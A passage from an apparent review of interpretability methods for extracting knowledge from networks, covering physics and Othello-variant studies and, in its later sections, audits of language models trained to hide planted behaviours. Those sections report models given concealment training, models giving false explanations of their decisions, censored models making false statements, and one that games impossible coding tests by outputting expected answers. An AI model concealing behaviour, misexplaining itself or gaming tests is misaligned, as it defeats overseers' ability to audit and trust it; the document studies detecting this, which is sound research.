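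The test covers speeds only up to 2.6 metres per second, the limit of the instrument, although the Doppler law also holds at higher speeds. It goes only 16% beyond the fastest motion in training, and most of the scaled movements are slower than the originals, so it provides little evidence about whether the network would follow the law at unfamiliar speeds. The recordings did include unfamiliar movement, because the single participant walked in changing directions instead of along the fixed paths used in training.

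The result for reversed motion is also less certain than the overall score suggests. In the earlier paper, when the researchers reversed the velocity, a network of the same design got the direction of the shift right for only about 70% of moments, compared with 50% for guessing. The two results may be compatible, because the slope gives more weight to fast motion, while the direction test counts every moment equally.

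### Half of the components

Chen and colleagues next looked for the parts of the network responsible for its response. The network has 18 components, 16 attention heads and two feed-forward blocks. A group of components that together produce some behaviour is called a circuit. They tested each candidate circuit in two ways:

- Sufficiency: run the network on the original movement, but give the circuit the activations from the scaled movement. If the circuit is sufficient, the output will change almost as much as if the whole input had been scaled.
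- Necessity: give the scaled activations to every component except the circuit. If the circuit is necessary, the output will hardly respond.

A step-by-step search found a circuit of nine components that recovered 91% of the network's consistency score. When only the other nine components received the scaled activations, the score fell to about −2.5. As a control, Chen and colleagues fed activations from unrelated moments into the circuit, and the score also dropped far below zero. Recovering the score therefore requires giving the circuit the right information about the scaled movement, and disturbing its components is not enough.

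The 91% depends partly on the baseline. A network that ignored the scaling would have a response of 1 for every factor and score about −2.2, not 0. Measured from −2.2, the nine components recover about 97% of the response. The smallest circuit, with three components, recovers about 85%, compared with only half on the researchers' own measure. The core of the mechanism may therefore be much smaller than half the network.

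Two of those three components are attention heads, one of which looks mostly at the earliest frames and the other at the latest, as one would expect if the network calculates velocity by comparing positions at different times. Chen and colleagues found that changing where the heads look reproduced the response much better than changing the information they pass on. They suggest that the network adjusts the time between the frames it compares according to the speed of the movement, but they did not test this directly.

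Linear probes on single heads in the circuit recovered the radial velocity with an r² of at most 0.21, but the heads together reached 0.76. Probing one head at a time would have missed most of the information. The nine components outside the circuit reached 0.35, although they contributed almost nothing to the response. Parts of the network therefore contain velocity information that they hardly use for this purpose.

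The Doppler law also predicts that some changes have no effect. Chen and colleagues removed the radial motion and scaled only the sideways motion, and the predicted frequency hardly changed. Tests like this are valuable because a network that responded to any faster movement would fail them.

### Energy that a network may not need

A physical law often implies that some quantity stays constant. The energy of a swinging pendulum, for example, is

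E = ½ω² − g cos θ

where θ is its angle, ω is now its angular velocity and g is gravity, for a pendulum of unit mass and length. But a network that receives θ and ω can compute the next state without calculating E. If a probe finds the energy anyway, does the network use it?

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, argue that it usually does not. They trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems, including a pendulum, an electrical circuit and a body in orbit. For the pendulum, a linear probe recovered the energy with an r² of 1.00. They then replaced the activations along the probe's direction with those from another state and measured

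τ = correlation between the change in the prediction and the difference in energy

τ was −0.01. When they trained a new output on the same frozen activations to predict the swing's highest angle, which depends only on the energy, τ rose to 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a conserved quantity.

The argument that a next-state predictor doesn't need energy is sound, but τ is a poor test of it. Liao and Cao describe the change in the prediction as the change in one output number, such as the next velocity. More energy makes a pendulum swing faster in either direction. Raising its speed from 1 to 2 changes the velocity by +1 if it is moving right and by −1 if it is moving left. These changes cancel out, so τ would be close to zero even in a network that used the energy to set the speed. It would still be close to zero if one replaced all the activations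 with those from the other state, which would change the prediction.

This also casts doubt on their rule for when networks use a conserved quantity. They report a strong effect when the quantity is linearly related to the output and no effect when it isn't. But the way τ is calculated should produce the same pattern whatever the network does. A better measure would predict the change for each state separately and compare it with the actual change.

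Liao and Cao left the original network unchanged and trained a new output to read energy from it, so their result does not show that the original network came to use energy. In their wave simulation, the network trained to predict the next state hardly encoded energy (r² = 0.13), and the 0.99 in their main table seems to come from a different network, trained to predict energy. They also report a τ of −1.02 for one system, which is impossible for a correlation.

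Their experiment with shortcuts is more convincing. They trained twelve networks on a task with a clue that worked only in the training data. Six relied on the clue, and their accuracy fell to 0.14 when it stopped working, while the other six scored 1.00. A probe recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve, so only the intervention distinguished the two groups. The reported correlation of 0.97 between the intervention's result and accuracy mostly reflects the gap between these groups, so it doesn't show that the intervention can rank networks within either group.

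### When an intervention fails, and when it works

An intervention can also fail to change the output because of the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports experiments in which the correct internal state and the effect of changing it were known. An ordinary linear probe recovered the state almost perfectly, but pushing the activations along its directions had hardly any effect. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights fitted the state more than ten times worse, yet interventions with it changed the output mostly as predicted. Without the penalty, a probe can probably rely on small variations in the activations that don't affect later layers. The most accurate probe is therefore not always the best one for testing whether a network uses a quantity, and a failed intervention is weak evidence that it doesn't.

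Success can also mean several things. In *Physics Steering* (2025), researchers found directions for properties such as swirling and diffusion in a network trained on physical simulations. Adding these directions changed the network's predictions accordingly, which the researchers take as a sign that it has learned genuine physical principles. The result shows that the predictions depend on these directions. But like the interventions on Leela's look-ahead, it doesn't show what the network computes with the information. More swirling in a predicted flow also doesn't mean that the flow obeys the equations of fluid motion.

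*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tested video generators with scenes in which a ball rolled left. Pushing the activations towards "right" made many of the balls roll right, more than asking for this in the prompt did. Pushing them towards "left" reversed none, but this is a weak control because the balls were already rolling left. A random push of the same size would be a better control, because it would show how often any disturbance reverses the ball.

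A known law allows a stricter test because it predicts the size of an effect. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) describes a measure that needs no probe and compares how strongly a network's forecast depends on a physical parameter with how strongly the real outcome does. If a heavier object should slide 10 centimetres less and the network predicts 6 centimetres less, the ratio is 0.6. The ratio can show that a network uses a parameter even when no linear probe can find it. However, the only information it uses from the network is the forecasts, so a curve-fitter that makes the right predictions would also score 1. The radar study measured the size of the response and also traced it to particular components.

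## Othello with changed rules: tests whose answer the researcher does not know

A known law allows stricter tests, but it also makes extraction easier. The researchers who recovered Newton's law and the Othello board from networks already knew what to look for, which a user of microscope AI would not.

Knowing the answer can influence an extraction at several points, beginning with the choice of what a probe should predict. Researchers compute a board probe's training labels from the rules of Othello, so someone who didn't know how discs change colour couldn't produce those labels.

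The choice of coordinates matters too. The logarithmic scales that Lemos and colleagues used in the solar-system study suit Newton's law especially well, but they would have helped much less with a force such as e^(−r) / r². Their symbolic regression could also only add, subtract, multiply and divide, which is enough to write Newton's law but not the other force. A researcher who didn't know the law would have to allow more operations, and the search would include many more wrong formulas.

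Finally, a researcher who knows the answer can use it to decide when to stop searching. Suppose a method finds the right formula with one in five choices of settings. Someone who tries ten settings has an 89% chance of seeing the right formula at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and will recognise it if it is Newton's law. If the law were unknown, they would have up to ten different formulas and no obvious way to choose between them. Internò and colleagues made a similar choice within a single formula when they kept the inverse-square term as the law and dismissed the sine term as noise. They probably could not have justified this without knowing Newton's law.

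### Interpreters that have read the answer

Researchers now also use language models as automatic interpreters that choose and run experiments on another network. According to Barez and colleagues, these models can use probes, sparse autoencoders and most other interpretability tools. But their training text includes a lot of physics and probably many papers on interpretability.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 against six published analyses of language models. In the best known, a small model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the published analysis describes the role of each attention head involved. The agent's explanations often matched the published ones. But when the researchers asked Claude about this analysis without any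 experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, which judged the matches, also showed signs of having memorized the analysis. For another task, Claude could guess a mechanism close to the published one.

This was easy to miss, because most of the agent's explanations didn't use the published terms and some were wrong. To test whether the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the agent did use the evidence. At lower levels of noise, it may have recognised the pattern in the unshuffled results or relied on memory, and the experiment can't show which.

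One remedy is to test the agent on a network compiled from a new program, since no explanation of that network has been published. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) lists several collections of compiled networks. But a compiled network has not learned anything from data, and a test of knowledge extraction needs a law that the network learned in training and that no interpreter has read about.

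### Three new games

*MetaOthello* by Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) provides such laws by changing the rules of Othello. It defines a game by its starting board, a validity rule that determines which moves a board allows, and an update rule that determines how a move changes the board. Standard Othello, which they call Classic, is one such game, and they add three others:

- NoMidFlip has the same starting board and validity rule as Classic, but only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour.
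- DelFlank starts with the discs spread out. A player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear from the board.
- Iago has the same rules as Classic, but a different symbol stands for each square.

Suppose Black plays A4 in a row with four white discs followed by a black one. (In DelFlank, this move also requires a black disc next to A4.) The row then changes as follows:

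| | A4 | B4 | C4 | D4 | E4 | F4 | G4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | empty | white | white | white | white | black | empty |
| After it in Classic | black | black | black | black | black | black | empty |
| After it in NoMidFlip | black | black | white | white | black | black | empty |
| After it in DelFlank | black | empty | empty | empty | empty | black | empty |

In NoMidFlip, White can now play G4, which traps the discs on E4 and F4 against the white disc on D4. In Classic, the row has no white disc left, so G4 traps nothing along it. The network receives only the moves, so it can learn the changed update rule only from its effect on which later moves are legal. Classic and NoMidFlip differ only when a move traps three or more discs in a line.

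Chawla and colleagues trained eight-layer networks of the same size as OthelloGPT. Networks for a single game learned from 20 million random games, and networks for a pair of games from 20 million of each. They scored each network's predictions with

score = 1 − D(ideal, network) / D(ideal, uniform guess)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability. If ten moves are legal and a network spreads 99% of its probability evenly over them, D is ln(0.1 / 0.099) ≈ 0.010. D is ln(6.5) ≈ 1.87 for a uniform guess over all 65 possible moves (64 squares and a pass), so the network scores 0.995.

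The networks trained on one game scored between 0.988 and 0.997, and those trained on two scored between 0.983 and 0.996. NoMidFlip had the lowest scores in both groups, but a network can evidently learn an unfamiliar update rule almost as well as the standard one. Classic and NoMidFlip often allow the same moves, so it would help to know how a network trained only on Classic scores on NoMidFlip. The difference between that score and 0.988 would show how much of the 0.988 depends on having learned the changed rule.

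### One board for several games

Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and empty squares, using the correct boards for each game. Within networks trained on two games, they then compared the probe directions for one game with those for the other. A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. They repeated the comparison after rotating one game's whole set of directions to fit the other's as closely as possible.

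| Directions compared | Similarity as found | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | slightly higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | about 0.03 | 0.68 |

The probes have only 192 directions, three for each square, in a space of 512 dimensions, so a rotation has enough freedom to raise the similarity of even random directions to 0.68, as the last row shows. The similarity of 0.98 for Iago is well above this baseline, but reporting only the rise from 0.03 to 0.98 would exaggerate the evidence.

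A further experiment with Iago is more convincing. The researchers found a single rotation that turns the network's activations on Classic games into its activations on the same games written in Iago's symbols. They then applied the rotation at one layer while the network processed new Classic games, and checked whether it predicted the right moves in Iago's symbols. The predictions were nearly perfect when the rotation was applied at any of the first seven layers. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9, much worse than guessing. The network therefore processes the board in much the same way whatever the squares are called. But the researchers needed to know which symbols matched to find the rotation, so the method wouldn't translate an unknown game.

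Chawla and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board in one game using the probe from the other. For instance, they used Classic's direction for a disc to change that disc during a DelFlank game. This worked nearly as well as using DelFlank's own direction, although the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.67.

This is good evidence that the network uses one board representation for both games, but it means finding that representation reveals little about the rules. A researcher who used a Classic probe on a network that also plays DelFlank could read and edit the board successfully without ever noticing that trapped discs disappear. To extract the update rule, the researcher has to compare the board before and after suitable moves, such as those that trap three or more discs.

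### Openings that fit both games

Many sequences of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. After such a sequence, a network trained on both games should average the move probabilities for the two games, weighted by how likely each game is. Suppose both games are equally likely, and ten moves are legal in Classic, eight in NoMidFlip and six in both. A move legal in both should get a probability of 0.5/10 + 0.5/8 = 0.1125, a move legal only in Classic 0.05, and a move legal only in NoMidFlip 0.0625.

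Chawla and colleagues found that the network represents the two boards almost identically except on squares where they are likely to differ. They traced how the network handles the conflict to a feed-forward block in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5 and the feed-forward block that follows it. The layer 4 block's output marks the squares where the two boards differ.

A test of these three components used moves that are legal in exactly one of the games. Of the probability the network gave to such moves, 48% normally went to those legal in Classic. Pushing the components towards Classic raised this to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. The same kind of push on another head in layer 5 had no effect.

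Switching the components off lowered the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. Most positions don't require the network to tell the games apart, so a researcher who tested it on ordinary positions could easily overlook the components that do this.

The network trained on Classic and DelFlank handles ambiguity differently. Of 20 million DelFlank games, only about 19 should still be legal in Classic after ten moves. When the researchers gave the network longer sequences that were legal in both games, it in effect treated them as Classic games, since probes recovered the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%.

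These results come from small networks that the researchers trained only once each, with equal amounts of data from the two games.

### Neither natural nor planted

A rule like NoMidFlip lies between a natural law and a planted rule. Experimenters choose it, as they would a planted rule, so they can pick one that no textbook contains and train a second network on a different rule for comparison. But the network learns it from all of its training data, as OthelloGPT learned ordinary Othello, rather than from a small set of extra examples given to a finished network. Nothing in the training encourages the network to hide the rule.

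Changed rules also reveal when a researcher or language model relies on the familiar answer. If an interpreter reports that a NoMidFlip network flips every trapped disc, it has probably assumed the standard Othello rules. The test only works while the rule is new. NoMidFlip and its code are now public, so future language models may have read about it, and each test should use a new rule.

### Changed rules in chess and physics

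Researchers have also changed the rules of chess. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants, including one without castling. In Torpedo chess, pawns can always advance one or two squares, and in Pawn-sideways they can also move sideways. To find out what the pieces are worth in each variant, the researchers predicted the results of 10,000 games from the difference in the number of each type of piece:

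predicted result = tanh(constant + w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + …)

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Dividing the weights by w₁ gives each piece's value in pawns:

| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for classical chess are close to the familiar 3, 3, 5 and 9. Tomašev and colleagues reasonably treat this as a calibration and infer that the values for the variants are probably about right too. Pawns are more mobile in Torpedo and Pawn-sideways, so it makes sense that other pieces are worth fewer pawns in those variants.

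But the values come from the results of games, not from the network's activations, so one could use the same method on games between people. The variants also don't test whether a network can learn the rules, because the game program supplies them to AlphaZero. They would be useful for testing Schut and colleagues' search for new concepts, since players have little theory of Torpedo chess to read into the results. Researchers would still have no list of correct concepts to check those results against.

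In physics, researchers have mostly used changed laws to test how well language models do science. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 laws, for example by changing an exponent, to produce 108 new ones, and places each in three experimental systems, for a total of 324 tasks. In each task, a language model chooses the inputs of a simulated experiment, receives the results and proposes a formula. *NewtonBench* changes the laws themselves because a model can recall a familiar law even when it has been rewritten in another form.

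GPT-5, the best of the 11 models from 2025 that Zheng and colleagues tested, found 90% of the easiest laws in the simplest system and 40% of the hardest laws in the most complex one. Some strong models did worse when they could run code. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fell from 51% to 41% overall. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these models used code to refine an adequate formula instead of looking for a better one. The models could not decide when to stop by comparing their formula with a known law. They did have help choosing variables, because each task specifies the relevant ones, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out.

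The benchmark *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) varies how much prior knowledge the model receives. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lets language models experiment on moving bodies in worlds with unfamiliar physics. The strongest models passed only half of the worlds and consistently failed where they had to uncover hidden structure.

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in 14 simulated rooms, each with one altered law, without telling them that there was a law to find. The models could move balls and boxes and build instruments. GPT-6 Astra discovered the law in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%.

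To count as a discovery, a report had to state the law correctly and support it with experiments. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports had enough support. In a separate room with ordinary physics, 36% of all reports claimed altered laws that did not exist or gave unsupported explanations of ordinary physics.

In all of these benchmarks, the language model experiments on a simulator that follows the law exactly. No other network has learned the law, so there are no activations to interpret. The benchmarks test whether a model can infer an unfamiliar law from evidence, as an automatic interpreter must, but not whether it can get that evidence from inside a network.

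### How a blinded test would work

The changed rules of *MetaOthello* could be used in a blinded test of knowledge extraction. One team would choose a rule at random and train a network on games that follow it. A second team would try to work out the rule from the network and submit its answer before the first team revealed the rule.

For example, the first team could keep the legal moves of Othello and change only which trapped discs change colour. A move can trap between one and six discs in a line. For each length, the team tosses a coin for every disc in the line, starting with the one next to the new disc. Heads means the disc changes colour. This takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 tosses, which gives about 2.1 million possible rules. Classic Othello is the rule where every toss comes up heads. A reader who guessed would have a 1.3% chance of getting 16 or more tosses right.

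The first team would have to check that the network follows the rule it was trained on. Lines of six trapped discs are rare, so the network may never learn what happens to them, and it would be unfair to test the readers on a rule the network had not learned. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) shows why the check is necessary. Its networks learned to classify strings of brackets from examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires the brackets to be properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies only the first. Some networks learned one rule and some learned the other from the same data, and the researchers could often tell which from the networks' attention patterns.

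The second team couldn't train the usual probes, because it couldn't compute the boards to use as labels. It would have to use a method that needs no labels, such as a sparse autoencoder, or compute boards from different guesses about the rule and see which guess produces boards that best fit the activations.

Both teams should agree on the scoring and a time limit beforehand, so that nobody can keep adjusting the method until the answer looks right. The score should count positions where the new rule and Classic differ, because otherwise the answer "ordinary Othello" would score fairly well. The teams should also score the evidence separately from the answer, as Yang and colleagues did.

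Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. One is a third team that receives only the network's predicted moves. If it did as well as the second team, looking inside the network would have added nothing. This could well happen, because the legal moves reveal the update rule. The other control is to train some of the networks on ordinary Othello, to see how often readers report a change that isn't there.

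Chawla and colleagues chose the rules, computed the boards and trained the probes themselves, so their test was not blinded. It is unclear whether anyone else has run a blinded test on a network trained on a changed law. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a different kind of blinded study, in which four people and two language models judged images meant to show what a network's features represent, without knowing which method had produced each image. There was no hidden rule to recover, so the study measured how clear the images were, not whether they were correct.

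A blinded test for planetary motion could use the same design. The first team would draw a force law at random from a wide range, simulate the orbits and train a network on them. If the law were e^(−r) / r², readers who used only the four basic operations couldn't write it down exactly. Comparing their results on laws like this with those on powers of r would measure how much the recovery of Newton's law depended on choices that suited that law.

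## Known laws and planted rules compared

In a blinded test on a changed game, the people searching for the changed rule would not know what it was. Researchers already run blinded tests on language models with planted rules, which are much larger than the networks trained on games. They often call these networks model organisms, after the animals that biologists study as stand-ins for other species. The main doubt about such tests is whether finding a planted rule resembles finding something a network learned in ordinary training.

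### How AuditBench plants and hides a behaviour

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety.

The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents that describe fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

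After this stage, the models often admitted to the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added concealment training. They collected conversations in which a model confessed, and had another language model rewrite the replies without the confession. In the milder version, the models learned to imitate the rewritten replies. In the stronger version, known as KTO, training also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

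The searcher is an agent built on another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model it is investigating and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then makes ten guesses, and a separate language model judges whether any of them describes the behaviour. This scoring is generous because someone looking for unknown knowledge would still have to find out which guess was right.

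### Which tools helped the agent

With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. All three use an auxiliary model to write many varied inputs and collect the responses, without using the network's internals.

Tools that read or change activations helped only on some models. On models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment training, the rate was about 34% with or without them. After the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. A researcher who tested only one of these groups could have concluded that interpretability tools help, make no difference or do harm, depending on the group.

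The averages across all tools varied even more. The agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training.

The agent also had to interpret what a tool found. One model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The features for this model concerned the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed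 the behaviour.

### How planting changes the result

The AuditBench results do not show why some models are harder to investigate. One training method may hide a behaviour better than another, or it may produce a weaker behaviour that is harder to notice. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated these explanations. They planted three harmless behaviours in models with about a billion parameters: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often.

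The versions still differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues trained one group of models directly and a second group to imitate the first group's answers. The two groups showed the behaviour about equally often. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations. On average, it led to the behaviour being correctly identified 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in the models trained to imitate them.

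They consider one of their seven methods more realistic than the others. It repeats a late stage of the model's original training with data altered to favour the behaviour, rather than adding the behaviour to a finished model. With this method, the oracle's success rate was only 10.8%. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake-baking models, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain these gaps.

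No simple rule predicts which models will be easy to extract knowledge from. The ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the original model and the tool. Cywiński and colleagues had worried that training on a small, narrow dataset leaves artificial traces in the activations, so they added ten times as much unrelated chat to their dataset. Szablewski and colleagues added an amount equal to the original data. With the chat added, the oracle did clearly worse in two of eight comparisons, clearly better in two and about the same in four.

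The tools also worked best when they could compare a model with a copy from before the rule was planted. Subtracting the copy's activations removes most of what the two models share and leaves traces of the new behaviour. This method isn't available for knowledge from ordinary training. For example, there is no copy of OthelloGPT that lacks only the knowledge of how discs change colour.

Planting can also damage a model's other abilities. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows two of the cake-baking models that express their false beliefs equally often. One answers ordinary questions normally, while the other repeats itself. An earlier post, *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), raised a similar concern. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it found that many released models follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than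 the models they came from.

Planting a behaviour crudely can damage a model in ways that make the behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activations into words. The planted behaviour was more visible in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

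Among models with planted medical biases, those with a racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), while those with a gender bias revealed less of it if they had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). These correlations don't establish that the damage caused the differences, but they make it hard to correct for damage, because it isn't clear whether a damaged model makes a tool look better or worse than it is.

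Wang and colleagues recommend moving a finished model part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

With q = 1 the model stays as it is, and with q = 0 the planted behaviour disappears. One model favours aggressive treatment for young patients. It showed this bias about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too rarely at q = 0.6. As q fell, its medical accuracy and style of reasoning became more like the original model's.

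Planted behaviours can also be fragile. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that most earlier kinds of model trained to withhold knowledge stopped withholding it after fine-tuning on unrelated data. They argue that a fair test needs a model that still has the knowledge and keeps withholding it after such fine-tuning.

Some planted behaviours may be too weak for a fair test. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened the smaller AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had made from Qwen3-14B, before running their experiment. They set criteria for how clearly a model had to show its behaviour compared with the original Qwen model, and kept seven models, each with a different one of the 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues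 had reported that all their larger models showed the intended behaviour more than the original Llama did, but a small increase may not be enough. If an agent finds nothing in a model whose behaviour barely appears, the failure can be interpreted in the same two ways as in the orbit studies.

### Random rules and false explanations

These distortions are serious, but planting lets the experimenter choose a rule that nobody could know beforehand, which few other tests allow. AuditBench doesn't take full advantage of this because its behaviours are familiar worries about AI, and an agent with ten guesses could sometimes find one by going through a list of common concerns. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used random rules instead.

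Each model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten facts, including the car's colour, year and horsepower. A random decision tree that uses one to four of these facts determines the answers. With two facts, the rule might be to buy red cars built after 2010 and cars of other colours built before 2010. Knowing about cars doesn't help anyone guess such a rule.

Zhong and colleagues also controlled whether and how the models explained their decisions. They trained one group to give truthful explanations, another to give false explanations based on irrelevant facts, and a third to answer only yes or no. They trained 20 models for each combination of three subjects, four levels of complexity and these three kinds of training, for a total of 720.

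The explanations matter because a model that explains its own rule makes other tools unnecessary. Zhong and colleagues state this as a limit on how much a tool can improve the best possible predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here, I is the information the tool's output adds about the model's answer beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new case provide. If a truthful explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and even a perfect tool can't help. If the explanation is false, a tool may add a lot.

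In the test, an agent saw ten decisions by a model, tried to work out the rule and predicted the model's other decisions. These are its average accuracies with different kinds of help:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
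| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact contributed to the model's answer, and circuit tracing looks for chains of features that lead to that answer. Only relevance patching and a simpler method of the same type helped consistently. Relevance patching's average gain was modest, at about four to six points. Among the models without a trained explanation, the gain was largest, about 6.5 points, for rules that use two or three facts, and fell to 3.6 points for the most complex rules. On the most complex rules, every method scored between 57% and 61%, while always giving the model's more common answer could score up to 60%.

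Because the rule was known, Zhong and colleagues could find out why most tools failed. They calculated each tool's importance score for every fact and tested what the scores depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on the fact itself, regardless of the rule. It detected that the model had read about a car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision. Probes have the same weakness, because they can find information that a network doesn't use.

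The models that give no explanation are a less convincing test of concealment. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of them and found that they had become worse at holding a conversation. They scored 47% on a scale where 100% means that their reasoning is indistinguishable from the original model's. Such a model may fail to explain a decision because it has stopped giving explanations in general, rather than because it is withholding the rule.

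The models with false explanations come closer to deception, since they follow one rule and describe another. Cywiński and colleagues built a similar test with a model that, for example, gives advice that assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. They confirmed that the model had learned the user's gender by asking it questions whose right answers depended on that fact. An Othello network can't provide a test like this because it only predicts moves and has no way to misreport what it has learned. This limitation matters little for microscope AI as first proposed, but more for anyone who wants to recover scientific knowledge from a language model that may not report it.

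### Facts that a developer trained its models to suppress

Some language models withhold knowledge even though no experimenter set them up to do so. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies two open models from the Chinese Qwen3 family. When asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of the Uyghurs, these models often refuse to answer, change the subject or make false statements. But they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge.

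The test has 90 questions on 12 subjects, along with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer could contain. To compile the facts, Casademunt and colleagues had an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer each question 20 times. They kept facts that appeared in at least three answers and that another model confirmed. These facts are a weaker ground truth than a rule book because both models could make the same mistake.

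Several methods made the Qwen3 models noticeably more truthful. The strongest also worked on much larger censored models, but no method eliminated false statements. The Qwen3 models could identify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate.

These results may not apply to knowledge that a model hides more thoroughly. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions they always refused. This gave them evidence that the models had the knowledge, but it also selected cases where the concealment was imperfect. The test also provides little evidence about extracting a law, because its answers are separate facts that no general rule connects.

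### Four kinds of test

Networks trained on games with changed rules share some features with each of the other tests:

| | Known law | Changed-rule game | Planted rule | Censored facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the rule? | Nature or the inventors of a game | Experimenters | Experimenters | No formal rule; the developer chose what to suppress |
| How did the network acquire it? | From all of its training data | From all of its training data | Usually from extra training of a finished model | Facts probably from general text, censorship from later training |
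| Is it hidden? | No | No | Often, through concealment training | Yes, by the developer's training |
| Can the searcher know it? | Yes, almost always | Not if the rule is new | Not if the experimenters keep it secret | Yes, from public sources |
| How sure is it that the network has it? | Fairly sure if its predictions fit the law, but it may reach them another way | The same, except that it may not have learned rare cases | Very sure for some models, but others barely show the behaviour | Fairly sure where it sometimes answers correctly, but not for every fact |
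| Size of the networks | Mostly about 100 million parameters or fewer | About 25 million | Mostly 1 to 70 billion | 8 and 32 billion, with some tests on larger models |

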